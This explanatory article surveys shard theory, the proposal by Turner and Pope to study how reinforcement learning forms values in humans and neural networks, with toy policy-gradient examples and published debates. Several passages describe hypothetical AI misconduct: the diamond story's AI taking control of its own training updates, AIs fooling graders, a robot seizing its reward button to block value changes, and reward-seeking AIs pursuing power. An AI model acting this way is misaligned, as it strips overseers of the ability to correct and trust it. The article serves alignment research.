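# Value formation: shard theory's proposal to study how training produces values

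## What is the proposal, and how is reward supposed to produce values?

Value formation is the process by which a person or an artificial neural network acquires values through learning. In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed that researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, should study this process directly. The more familiar plan was to write down a correct objective and then get an AI to pursue it. Turner and Pope wanted to know which values a given course of training will produce, and they considered humans the best available case for finding out. Their account of how humans form values is called shard theory.

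Shard theory takes most of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which actions followed by reward become more likely in similar situations. Reward here is only a number, which the training process computes after the system acts and uses to set how much to strengthen or weaken what the system just did. Training produces a policy, the system's mapping from situations to actions. A capable system also has a world model, the learned concepts and predictions with which it represents its surroundings. It can learn much of this without reward through self-supervised learning, in which it predicts what it will observe next and corrects its errors. Language models get most of their knowledge this way, by predicting text.

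Alignment researchers commonly divide their problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a training objective that would be good if a system pursued it. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Suppose a household robot earns reward whenever its camera sees no dirt. If the robot pursued a dirt-free camera view, it might sweep the dirt under the rug, which would be an outer alignment failure. If training instead made it value running the vacuum cleaner, whether or not there was dirt, that would be an inner alignment failure. Turner came to think that this division turns one hard problem into two harder ones.

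### People who care about diamonds

Turner and Pope published their argument in "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" on 14 July 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers read. The post became the first of twelve in *Shard Theory* (2022), by Pope, Turner and colleagues.

Turner and Pope started from a well-known exercise in which the goal is to design an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. Diamond is a simple physical substance, so the exercise sets aside what is good and leaves only the question of how to make a machine care about anything in the world. They saw the appeal, but nobody knows whether such an idealised maximiser has a neat design, or whether looking for one would teach us anything about the minds that training actually produces.

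Some people, however, do want actual diamonds and wouldn't settle for convincing photographs. No newborn wants a diamond, so some chain of causes must lead from the newborn's brain to the adult's desire. A researcher who traced that chain would know at least one way a learning process can produce a value directed at an object in the world.

In Turner and Pope's view, alignment researchers had largely left human beings unexamined. They illustrated this with a story about an alien who visits Earth and leaves behind billions of trained "protein computers", which represent humans and are intelligent and care about things. An engineer who wanted to know how training produces values would surely study these machines and their training before theorising about an ideal machine that nobody has built.

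Shard theory's proponents wanted to find the mechanism that forms values in people, which one could then look for, or try to build, in a different kind of system. They did not conclude that AI systems will turn out the way people do.

Turner and Pope guarantee only that a causal explanation exists. It may be long, present neuroscience may be unable to find it, and engineers may be unable to reproduce the step that matters. The guarantee also concerns people who like diamonds among many other things. No human has tried to fill the universe with diamonds, so the human case is of little use to somebody who wants a diamond maximiser. Turner and Pope could accept this limitation because they doubted that training normally produces single-minded maximisers.

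Pope made a bolder case in June 2023 on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023). He gave a weak and a strong reason for studying how humans form values. His weak reason, which almost anybody in the field could accept, was that if an AI's behaviour is to match human values, it helps to know what those values are, how they arise and how they change. His strong reason was that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same underlying process that forms them in people.

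Pope explained this with the example of copying a painting. A printed photograph will reproduce the visible surface better than any copyist could. But if the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint also matters, a copyist who repeats the process that made the original will get these partly right without having thought of them, while a print will lack them altogether. Developers can usually train for what they can measure, but Pope worries that they will miss the parts of human values that nobody knew to measure.

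Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that a camera at least gives fine control over what it does capture, and that good cameras are easier to find than good painters. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there. In his view, deep learning is the only method that has so far produced capable systems, so there is no more exact engineering approach, the equivalent of a camera, to choose instead.

This assumes much more than the July argument did. Copying a process carries over its unnoticed good properties only if the copy is faithful in the respects that matter. A researcher who only wants to understand the human mechanism need not assume that it is, but Pope more or less did. He said he was comfortable describing the main mechanism of human learning as loss minimisation and reward signals, with a large amount of prediction and a little reinforcement learning on top, much as in a language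 model.

### Two projects under one name

Turner and Pope distinguish two projects that are both called "shard theory". One is a theory of human values, with claims about brains, genes and babies. The other is a way of studying AI systems, in which researchers analyse how values form during deep learning and try to predict what those values will be like.

Shard theory's account of human values and its account of values in neural networks could each fail without the other. If genes turned out to install some human values directly, that would be strong evidence against the account of human values. A network that starts from random weights has no genes, though, and might still form values in the way Turner and Pope describe. But there would be less reason to believe that it does, because much of the support for the account came from the human case.

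Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, presented a single research programme on how the rewards a learner receives relate to the values it ends up with, in both trained networks and people. He acknowledged that certain facts about people that the account could not explain might prove it false. Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, asked himself whether he agreed with shard theory and decided that the question was confused. He recommended treating the theory as a set of related claims and judging each separately. This is sound advice for the mechanism below, since some parts of it are far more widely accepted than others.

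### What counts as a value

Turner and Pope use "value" for any influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. For example, a man who values his friends does not think of them while doing his taxes, but when one of them calls in distress, the value becomes active and inclines him to put the taxes aside.

Shard theory's definition of a value is unusually broad, as its proponents acknowledged. A value doesn't have to be important, consistent or approved of, so a craving for sugar qualifies just as a commitment to honesty does. This breadth suits a theory of how influences on behaviour arise. It suits alignment less well, because people who want an AI to respect human values usually aren't thinking of food cravings.

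Filan pressed Pope on roughly this point. Pope had said that people obviously use their values to compare and rank plans, but that their values also shape which plans and predictions occur to them. Someone asked to imagine getting a person's mother out of a burning building will first think of firefighters carrying her to safety, and hardly anyone will think of the building exploding and throwing her body clear. Similarly, many people told about an experiment that penalises groups of beetles for breeding too fast will guess that the beetles evolve to restrain themselves, a guess that reflects human ideals but is poor evolutionary biology.

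Filan replied that much of what comes to mind is just easy or familiar, and asked how to tell values from habits. Pope began his answer with "sort of" and said that the parts of our thinking we call values are mostly those that other people encourage and that we want to keep on reflection. A programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript would happily take a pill that reversed this, but would refuse one that made him a worse person. Pope's answer on AXRP therefore uses approval, which the definition omits, to distinguish values from habits. It treats the distinction as a matter of degree and doesn't give a structural feature that would identify a value inside a brain or a network.

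A shard is a set of contextually activated computations that steer decisions and grew out of similar past rewards. The term is used a little loosely, and a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, applies it to the influence on decisions instead (*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, 2022). It is clearer to use "shard" for the computations and "value" for their effect on what the person does.

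### A baby and a pouch of juice

The mechanism appeared in full in September 2022, in Turner and Pope's post "The shard theory of human values". They rested it on three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex starts out locally random. Genes may lay out its large-scale plan, but they do not wire up the particular circuits that will later recognise a face or want a drink.
- The brain does self-supervised learning. It constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns from its mistakes.
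- The brain does reinforcement learning. Genetically fixed reward circuits respond to simple signals such as sugar on the tongue, and the mental activity that led up to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations.

Pope later qualified the assumption about the cortex. He said that the genome does specify some starting structure, but that this structure contains little information about behaviour, and that the genome specifies a few circuits exactly. The rest of this section sets aside how well neuroscience and genetics support the assumptions and describes what Turner and Pope think happens if they hold.

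A newborn moves more or less at random. When juice reaches its tongue, the sugar sets off a reward circuit, and the brain has to decide which of its recent activity to credit. Udell suggested that the rule could be as crude as taking every computation from the last thirty seconds, removing those that were already running before then, and strengthening the rest. This would also strengthen many pointless twitches, but twitches don't reliably come before sugar, so they gain little over time. The computation that amounts to "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it and drink" gets stronger every time it works, though at this stage it is only a reflex.

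Meanwhile, learning to predict gives the baby a rough world model, in which objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. Suppose the pouch is behind the baby, and its world model places it there. If the baby happens to turn round and see the pouch, the reflex takes over, the sugar arrives, and this time part of the credit goes to the turning. After enough repetitions, the baby turns round because it takes the juice to be behind it. Its juice-seeking, once triggered by the sight of the pouch, is now triggered by something closer to a belief. Most of the later argument depends on this step. Other actions that lead to the reward can be strengthened in the same way. In Udell's version, which uses a lollipop instead of juice, a baby that screams until somebody brings the sweet within reach will have both its screaming and its reaching strengthened.

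The same process also produces planning. The baby has already learned, through self-supervised learning, to predict roughly what its movements will bring about. A computation of the form "if this movement is likely to bring a pouch into view, make it" will therefore tend to lead to reward, and so will short strings of such computations. The result is a crude planner that can combine several steps.

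By now the baby wants more than one thing, for example to reach both the juice and a friendly adult in the room. If it kept turning from one to the other, it would reach neither, so reward tends to weed out dithering and favour coherent plans. Turner and Pope use the word "bidding" for the way shards influence the choice of plan. When the juice shard is active, it pushes the planner in ways that made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. Turner and Pope guessed that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one, and did not mean "bidding" to suggest a committee of little people.

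The same process is also meant to produce values such as friendship. In an example CHAI picked out, a person sees a friend smile and receives reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, the person develops a lasting inclination towards friendship that becomes active around the right people.

Turner and Pope expect the baby to end up valuing juice rather than the firing of its own reward circuit. They reason that reward can strengthen only computations that were active when it arrived, and those had to do with pouches, reaching and turning round. The baby had no concept of a reward circuit, so reward could not strengthen any thoughts about one. By the time the child is old enough to learn about such circuits, it already has a planner that responds to juice, friends and many other things, and it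 judges the idea of stimulating the circuit directly by how that would affect those things.

Udell uses heroin as an illustration. Most people know that the drug would strongly activate their reward circuitry, and most avoid it because they can foresee wanting heroin and neglecting everything they now care about. The example fits the account, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as fear of illness or prison, and some people who know the risks take heroin anyway. The example of the baby doesn't settle whether the reasoning holds for learning systems in general, including ones that understand their own training.

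### What the account leaves open

Turner and Pope listed several things they had not explained, including moral reflection, cultural learning and learned reinforcers. Learned reinforcers are things such as money or praise that come to act as rewards although no gene could have specified them. These are large gaps for a theory of human values, because much of what people would most want an AI to respect comes from argument and upbringing, and very little comes from innate rewards such as sugar.

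In Udell's sketch of moral reflection, shards that are active in different situations search for one rule that satisfies each shard in the situations where it is active. What the rule requires elsewhere is left to chance. This process resembles a philosopher testing a theory against intuitions. Udell also admitted a difficulty. People get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and with no new punishment to teach them. He had no good explanation of how this understanding could guide learning, since a crude circuit deep in the brain has no access to it.

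The published account also has little on how simple rules for grabbing juice develop into the shards Udell describes, which are clever enough to scheme against each other, as when a student turns down a prestigious law school for fear of what it would do to her character. Someone worried about powerful AI would want to understand exactly this transition.

The central term, "shard", also had no precise definition. At the end of 2022 there was no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent, and no specific account of how a planner weighs the shards' bids and combines them into an action. In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, published in January 2023, the researcher who writes as Beren (2023) said he had at first been confused about why a trained agent should repeat what had earned reward in the past instead of aiming at reward itself. The reason had since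 become obvious to him, but he could offer only a best guess about why the agent's behaviour should split into separate shards, or what it would mean for shards to compete inside a neural network.

Three years later LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, a reference entry last edited in January 2026, still describes shards informally, as contextually activated computations that steer behaviour. There is now at least one idea for a definition that a programmer could use. Each step of reinforcement learning changes a network's weights, and one can record each step's changes as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few recurring patterns, could then sort the changes into overlapping groups. Two rewards would count as similar if they changed the weights in similar ways, and a shard would be one of the recurring patterns.

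Practical obstacles may make the idea unworkable. The lists are enormous, so storing them would take a lot of space and training the autoencoder would take a lot of compute, and a few patterns may not be enough to rebuild them. Reinforcement learning on an already trained language model seems to change rather few of its weights, which is mildly encouraging. The idea is still only a proposed experiment, with no results.

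## Why study training instead of specifying the right objective?

In December 2022, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argued that even this unfinished account gave researchers reason to abandon a plan that many of them took for granted (Turner, 2022).

Under this approach, developers find an objective that captures what people want. It must correctly evaluate any plan a very capable AI might think of, a requirement Turner calls robust grading. They train the AI on that objective and get it to care only about scoring well on it. Turner took this description from an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Turner found the terms "outer" and "inner" unhelpful, but he said his criticism did not apply equally to every division of the problem that uses those names.

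### Diamonds and evaluations of diamonds

Suppose the developers want diamonds, and they grade each plan by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect it to produce. If everything goes as intended, the AI searches for plans with high grades. Turner objects that such an AI doesn't care about diamonds. It will make them if that is the only way it can find to get the top grade, but it would prefer a plan that tricks that person into a higher estimate. He compares this to building a machine that cares only about toasters and then arranging the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds.

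Turner was 95% confident that any such objective can be fooled. The space of possible plans is enormous, the AI searching it would be superintelligent, and real tasks rarely have a clear test of success. Developers would need a grader that their own AI could not fool. Researchers had also failed to write a safe objective for human values, for making diamonds, and even for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Because simplifying the goal had helped so little, Turner thought the trouble probably lay in the grading rather than in alignment being very hard.

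One objection is that an agent that wants diamonds must also compare plans, so it has a grader of its own, which its search could fool too. Turner answers that such an agent is looking for diamonds, and a high rating is only a by-product. A man who wants to spend time with his friends will not look for a plan that tricks him into overestimating that time, because he can foresee that he would end up daydreaming alone. Caring about diamonds therefore removes the motive to fool the grader, but the grader can still overrate plans by accident. Anyone who picks the top-rated of many options will tend to pick one they have overrated, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse, and Turner concedes that his diamond-loving AI would suffer from it a little.

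Turner also saw no reason why the training signal should resemble the goal. He compared the signal to a chisel, which need not look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't her goal. But he was happy to reward only winning in chess, which has an exact winning condition.

Turner considered it unnatural and unnecessary to make an AI care about only one thing. He expected an AI that strongly valued protecting people and also valued paperclips to protect people and make paperclips. The same effort can often serve more than one value, as when a shopper buys apples and bananas on one trip. He admitted that a weak value might not last. A person whose dislike of spiders matters only when a spider is in the room may decide that the dislike is silly and have it treated, and an AI might get rid of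 a weak concern for people in the same way.

Turner's evidence that exclusive pursuit is unnatural came from humans. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade, for example, is not trying to activate his reward circuitry. Turner estimated that this evidence was worth about one bit, enough to double the odds in his favour, which is modest given how confident the essay is.

### What reward does to the weights

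Much of this rests on an earlier post, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which came out in July. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. He thought many researchers expected reinforcement learning to produce such systems, partly because textbooks describe the whole subject as maximising reward. The simplest policy gradient methods change a network's weights by this rule:

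new weights = old weights + learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)

Here π(action | situation) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took, and the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Reward appears only as a multiplier, so a large reward produces a large step towards repeating the action, a negative reward produces a step away from it, and zero reward produces no step. The rule doesn't require the network to represent reward or to have it as a goal.

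In a small example, an agent can move right or left, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. One input, c, is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The other, e, is always 1 because the level always ends on the right. The agent moves right with probability p = σ(w1·c + w2·e), where σ turns any number into a probability and σ(0) is one half. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 1.

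The gradient for a move right is (1 − p) times (c, e). In the first episode the coin is on the right and the agent happens to go there, so the weights become (0.5, 0.5). Then the developers put the coin on the left. The two weights now cancel out, so the agent is equally likely to go left or right. Suppose it goes left. The gradient for a move left is −p times (c, e), which is (0.5, −0.5) here, so the weights become (1, 0).

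| Experience so far | Weights | Reaches a coin on the right | Reaches a coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| One rewarded move right | (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 50% |
| Then one rewarded move left | (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |

The agent now follows the coin because its experience changed, though the reward rule stayed the same. If the developers had kept the coin on the right, a second success would have raised both weights to about 0.77. The agent's success rate in training would have risen to 82%, but it would still have been indifferent when the coin was on the left. And if the agent had gone right when the coin was on the left, it would have received zero reward and learned nothing.

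The starting point also matters. An agent that begins with weights (0, 3) has a strong habit of going right. It will go left only about once in twenty episodes, so it seldom earns the reward that would correct the habit. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose earlier training affects which strategies they try first. Given enough episodes with coins on both sides, though, the agent will learn to follow the coin from any starting point, so the starting point matters most when training is short or narrow.

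All this concerns the agent's dispositions to move one way or the other, and its two weights don't amount to the values of a mind. The agent also has no input that represents reward, so no training could have made it a reward optimizer.

Turner has since amended his argument twice. He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but in November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The coin example is a counterexample to his original claim, because the update strengthened the weights on both inputs even though the agent's first move was random and neither input had influenced it. This weakens the reasoning about the baby and the juice, because a network that represents reward without acting on it could in principle come to act on it. Turner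 accepted this possibility, but thought that training more easily extends reasoning the system already uses.

In September 2023 he restricted the post to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan using a model of what each action will lead to. That scope is much narrower than the title suggests, and even within it a network may learn to pursue reward. For example, a network with a memory might choose between two levers and see the reward from each choice, while its trainers occasionally switch which lever gives the reward. A policy gradient can teach the network to change levers after a few failures, and it will keep doing so after training stops. The network then tracks and pursues reward, even though the method that trained it does no planning.

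### A story about diamonds

In October 2022, Turner tried to show what an alternative to specification would look like by telling a story in which ordinary methods produce an AI that makes many diamonds. The exercise ignores human values, so the story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone.

Training begins with a large network that has learned to predict what it observes and to imitate people steering robots in simulation, some of whom approach diamonds because they want them. The network therefore already has a concept of a diamond. Developers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or some other shiny white object, so that "diamond" is the simplest concept that separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. They do this early, before the AI knows enough about its training to behave well for strategic reasons.

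The developers then train the AI on harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, that always end with a diamond. Every task therefore strengthens the diamond shard, but only mazes strengthen a shard for mazes. Later the developers let the AI choose between two certain diamonds and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for choosing the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average. Eventually the AI understands its training well enough to see that further updates might make it care less about diamonds. That would lead to fewer diamonds, so it takes control of the updates.

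Turner did not present this as a forecast, and he listed open problems. One is how to ensure that the right concept forms. Another is what happens to an AI's desire to be near diamonds when it thought it was a robot and then discovers that it is running on a server farm.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the diamond problem originated, doubted most of Turner's proposal. He argued that an AI will not learn to think by walking up to diamonds, and that the tasks that do teach it to think will also instil other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Turner replied that this was fine because he had never promised an AI that wanted only diamonds. Soares also expected the AI to value things closely correlated with diamonds, such as glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond rather than the diamond's existence.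 Turner called this one of his main worries, but thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably solve it.

Soares and Turner disagreed most deeply about reflection. Many people could never kill a hundred thousand others one at a time but could drop a bomb that killed as many. A person who notices this might decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about the people in front of him, and Soares saw no way to predict which. He expected conflicts between an AI's shards to resolve just as unpredictably. Turner answered that an AI whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds will reject any change to itself that it expects to result in fewer diamonds. He found this argument strong but wanted more work on it, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

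Turner's answer works if the diamond shard controls the AI's decisions when the AI begins to revise itself. Soares doubted that it would, and the story gives no way to measure how strong the shard would be by then. Soares also objected that the original problem was to build an AI that definitely optimises one simple thing, because solving it would teach researchers how to direct a mind towards a chosen goal. Turner thought choosing that problem had been a mistake.

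### Does varied training select for the pursuit of reward?

Turner argued in July 2022 that AIs won't necessarily want reward just because training selects for those that get more of it. By the same reasoning, people would pursue genetic fitness because evolution selected for it, but they mostly don't. And if an agent gets reward only at a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal, so selection alone doesn't determine which the agent will want.

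That December, Lawrence Chan (who posts as LawrenceC) gave a better version of the argument. As tasks become more varied, fewer things correlate with reward across all of them. An agent that pursues reward itself will do well on every task, while one that pursues red objects will do badly whenever the goal is blue.

Extending the coin example shows the force of this point. The agent no longer has an input for the end of the level, but it has a new input that is +1 or −1 for the side where it expects reward. It trains on three tasks, with a coin, a gem and a key, each with its own input and weight, and makes one rewarded move in each task. The weights for coin, gem and key reach 0.50, 0.38 and 0.29. The weight on expected reward grows in every task and reaches 1.17. If the key is then on one side and the expected reward on the other, the agent will go for the reward 71% of the time.

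However, the example assumes that the agent accurately expects reward from the start, which Turner disputes. His trash-collecting robot starts without that expectation. By the time it learns that a person presses a button to reward it, it already cares about trash, so it has the same reason to leave the button alone as the child who already wants juice and friends. Pope remarked that the robot might still want to control the button to stop people from changing its values, which would still worry those people. A language model, by contrast, may have been trained on a lot of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, and Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that case.

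*Physics of RL* (2026) explores the trade-off in a mathematical model. In the model, a system that is less likely to reason about reward at the start needs more varied training before such reasoning becomes dominant, but enough variety always makes up for a low starting probability. If this also holds for real systems, Turner's argument will get weaker as developers train on more kinds of tasks.

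Turner replied to Chan that training updates a system only on what has happened to it. Suppose AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, could have earned a million points by exploiting a glitch that required 300 exact consecutive actions. It would never have found that sequence, so training could not have selected for it. Turner gave a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding mainly by reward, or by something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they care about it at least somewhat. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, added that developers don't want reward-seeking and will adjust training to avoid it. Chan answered that developers would then be selecting on a second measure, and the system might learn to pursue both. He thought such behaviour quite likely by default but far from inevitable.

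*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) puts these positions into one framework. It counts a motivation as fit if the behaviour it causes during training leads training to preserve that motivation. If fitness depends only on reward, very different motivations can be equally fit. One AI might want reward itself. Another might want paperclips in the distant future and earn reward now to keep its influence. A third might have a collection of narrow drives that together produce the same behaviour, which is the closest of the three to Turner's shards.

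Varied training tasks make a patchwork of narrow motives less likely, because a general motive already favors the right action in an unfamiliar task. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a small patchwork would be enough. The outcome also depends on what the system was like before reinforcement learning and on which motives a network can represent most simply.

The framework has a limit that supports Turner's position. An AI that is penalised early for a trick may never try it again, even if a subtler version would earn more reward. If training contains many such episodes, fitness predicts little and one has to study the history of training. A sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026), acknowledges that the model also leaves out an AI's own reflection, which may be the main cause of its motivations. It also explains why differences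 in motivation matter even when behaviour in training is identical. An AI that cheats on tests out of narrow habit is unlikely to find new ways of seizing power, while a capable AI that wants reward has a reason to look for them.

### From shards to a coherent agent

Reflection is also the part of value formation that shard theory explains least. Critics objected that it doesn't show how simple rules develop into shards that bargain with one another. In their view, the mystery had always been how a collection of crude habits becomes a rational agent, and shard theory had only moved that problem inside the agent's mind. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He had begun writing pseudocode for how shards might plan and reflect, but he stopped publishing on the theory before getting much beyond the basics.

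In the diamond story, one of the AI's shards steers it toward looking at nearby diamonds, which may make it miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred more somewhere else. The AI would do better by its own values if it acquired those first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards, so its shards have reason to agree on a single policy. Turner expected many shard-based minds to end up this way with something like one utility function, a fixed ranking of outcomes that governs every choice. This did not trouble him, because the minds' existing values would determine the function.

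But then it matters a great deal which function they choose. Power is useful for almost any goal, so many kinds of task will strengthen a shard for seeking it, and the story's AI does acquire one. If the final bargain gives human interests too little weight, the outcome could be bad for people even though nobody wrote the objective down. Studying value formation may be a better way to influence the result, but we would still need to know which objective would be safe for a powerful agent to pursue.

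### How much control is left?

Exact control over a reward function is of limited use to developers who can't predict what the reward will do to the network. Turner considered the objection that specification is still the better tool, because developers can write any reward function they like but have little direct control over the values a network learns. He accepted this difference in control, but was prepared to set aside even a theorem he had proved about how to keep the same policies optimal when changing how much an agent discounts future reward.

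Turner illustrated this with a deliberately simple scheme in which you reward the AI whenever it makes you smile. The scheme is hopeless as a specification, but Turner argued that nobody knew what values it would produce, and that researchers who couldn't settle that question had little business debating far more elaborate schemes. He granted that a plan isn't safe just because nobody knows how it will fail.

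In the coin example, the developers can also get the behaviour they want by moving the coin. They know to move it because they can see that the two inputs always agree. Nobody has a list of such inputs for a large network. The reward function also still matters, even if it only shapes the network. If disobeying instructions sometimes earns more reward than following them, training will push against obedience. Turner thought it better, other things being equal, to reward good behaviour and penalise bad.

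He did not expect a theory precise enough to predict which training would produce which values, at least not in time, but he thought even rough attempts would reveal a lot. He also said he would become more pessimistic about the approach if it had yielded no experimentally confirmed insights within about a year.

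## Are humans good evidence about how AI systems get their values?

Turner's case against specifying an objective uses several human examples, including a soldier who throws himself on a grenade and a child who already wants juice. These examples are evidence about AI only if people get their values in roughly the way Turner and Pope describe, and if artificial networks resemble people in whatever makes that process work.

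### What genes can reach

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) argued that most human values must be learned. He began with an engineering problem in which developers want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn what a tree is, but before training they can't tell which of its circuits will hold the concept or in what form. So they can't write a program in advance to read off how many trees the AI believes there are.

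Turner argues that genes are in the same position with respect to a brain. People learn what death is, and the concept probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the cortex, so genes can't hardwire a circuit that makes people afraid whenever they think about death. Genes also can't directly detect that a person is thinking about cheating on a partner. But the nerve cells of the retina are in a predictable place, and Turner doesn't object to the idea of an innate detector that responds to cute faces and triggers a reward.

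Genes might be able to locate the concept of a person if it reliably forms at a certain position relative to the brain's detectors for edges and shapes. Turner answered that the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently, yet blind people care about others. He put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people at under 4%. He later gave an 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of mental event, then cut it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute over whether chicks' pecking is innate. Lorenz had said it was, and Lehrman replied that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman's reply is a good reason to distrust the word "innate", but it doesn't show that reward plays any part in pecking.

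Commenters on Turner's essay suggested ways around the obstacle. One was that animals had circuits for finding food and avoiding danger long before anything like a cortex existed, so evolution could have connected the newer learning system to them through bodily sensations such as hunger. Another was "proxy matching", in which a crude innate circuit only has to pick out the right learned circuit during a critical period, after which the learned one takes over. For example, a duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother.

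Pope himself raised a difficult case for shard theory on the AXRP podcast. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although all their experience of it had been unpleasant.

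Pope's explanation, taken from Steven Byrnes, is that genes set up a predictor for the taste of salt. Experience connects this predictor to the rat's concept of the sprayer, wherever in the brain that concept is. When the body lacks salt, an innate rule makes anything that predicts salt attractive. This saves part of Turner's argument, since the genome contains nothing about sprayers. But the rats' new desire did not grow out of past reward, as a shard is supposed to. Pope didn't think this was very different from ordinary reinforcement learning. He described it as learning behaviour for several kinds of reward, with the genes switching between them.

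### What heritability shows

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Turner and Pope had reinvented the blank slate, the view that experience accounts for nearly everything in the mind. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he objected that genes don't need to scan a finished organ to build one. If they did, no genome could produce a spine or a retina. The objection misses Turner's point, because building a spine doesn't require finding a concept that the animal has learned.

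Miller's figures are a more serious challenge. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. Political values and the main personality traits are each about 40% heritable, and researchers have also found genetic influence on religiosity, moral intuitions and vegetarianism.

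Heritability is the share of the differences within a population that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Doubling the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins therefore gives a rough estimate of a trait's heritability. If identical twins correlated at 0.6 on a scale of conservatism and fraternal twins at 0.4, the estimate would be 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4.

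A heritability estimate applies to one population at one time, and it doesn't show how genes produce the differences between people. Genes build legs, for example, but the number of legs people have is barely heritable, because most people with fewer than two have lost one through injury or illness. Turner, replying to a reader whose objections were much like Miller's, wrote that mathematical ability appears to be heritable even though our ancestors faced no selection for it. Genes might affect how well certain regions of the cortex learn, or how their neurons first connect, without specifying any mathematics.

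Pope said on AXRP that he was not a blank slatist and would guess that any given value is about half genetic. For example, someone whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably grow up to like sweets. Filan asked how this could work for religiosity, which seems less directly tied to innate rewards. Pope suggested that genes might make the feeling of awe more rewarding for some people than for others. When Filan asked how genes could affect the response to awe if the brain has to learn that emotion, Pope answered that emotions may produce broad electrical patterns that an innate circuit could detect. That is possible, but he had no evidence that it explains why some people are more religious than others.

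Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade with age. But their influence on intelligence grows, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. A reply to Miller pointed out that innate rewards can themselves change as a person develops, most obviously at puberty. Small innate differences can also compound. A child who finds company slightly more rewarding than other children do will seek more of it, and so have more chances to learn to value it.

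Miller's evidence rules out a simple version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and only upbringing makes people differ, but it does not show that genes install ready-made values. He also cited brain-imaging studies that found heritable patterns of connection throughout the cortex. These are less damaging to the theory, because Turner and Pope had accepted that genes could set the cortex's large-scale layout and claimed only that its local wiring starts out random.

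Learning can also affect something as basic as how long a line looks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. A 1966 study of 16 societies found that American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari were unaffected.

### Byrnes's innate drives

When Filan asked why anyone should believe the three assumptions about the brain, Pope first referred him to a fifteen-post series by Byrnes. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with no useful content, and a much smaller steering subsystem of mostly innate circuits. Learned predictors connect the two by estimating what a thought is likely to lead to, and the steering subsystem responds to these estimates with reward, stress hormones and so on.

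Chan contrasted Byrnes's account with shard theory. According to Chan, Byrnes treats social instincts and complex drives such as disgust as innate, whereas the baby in Turner and Pope's account has to learn even to listen to authority. Byrnes replied in a comment on Chan's post that he more or less agreed that genes can specify only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. He said the disgust reaction is innate, but people learn the concept of something disgusting and learn to connect it with the reaction. He suspected that some simple innate reactions help people form status hierarchies, though he didn't know what they were.

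The disagreement is mostly about how much the innate part contains. In the discussion of Miller's essay, Byrnes estimated that describing our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. On that estimate, most of the detail is learned, as Turner and Pope would expect. But thousands of lines could describe much more than a taste for sugar and a liking for smiles.

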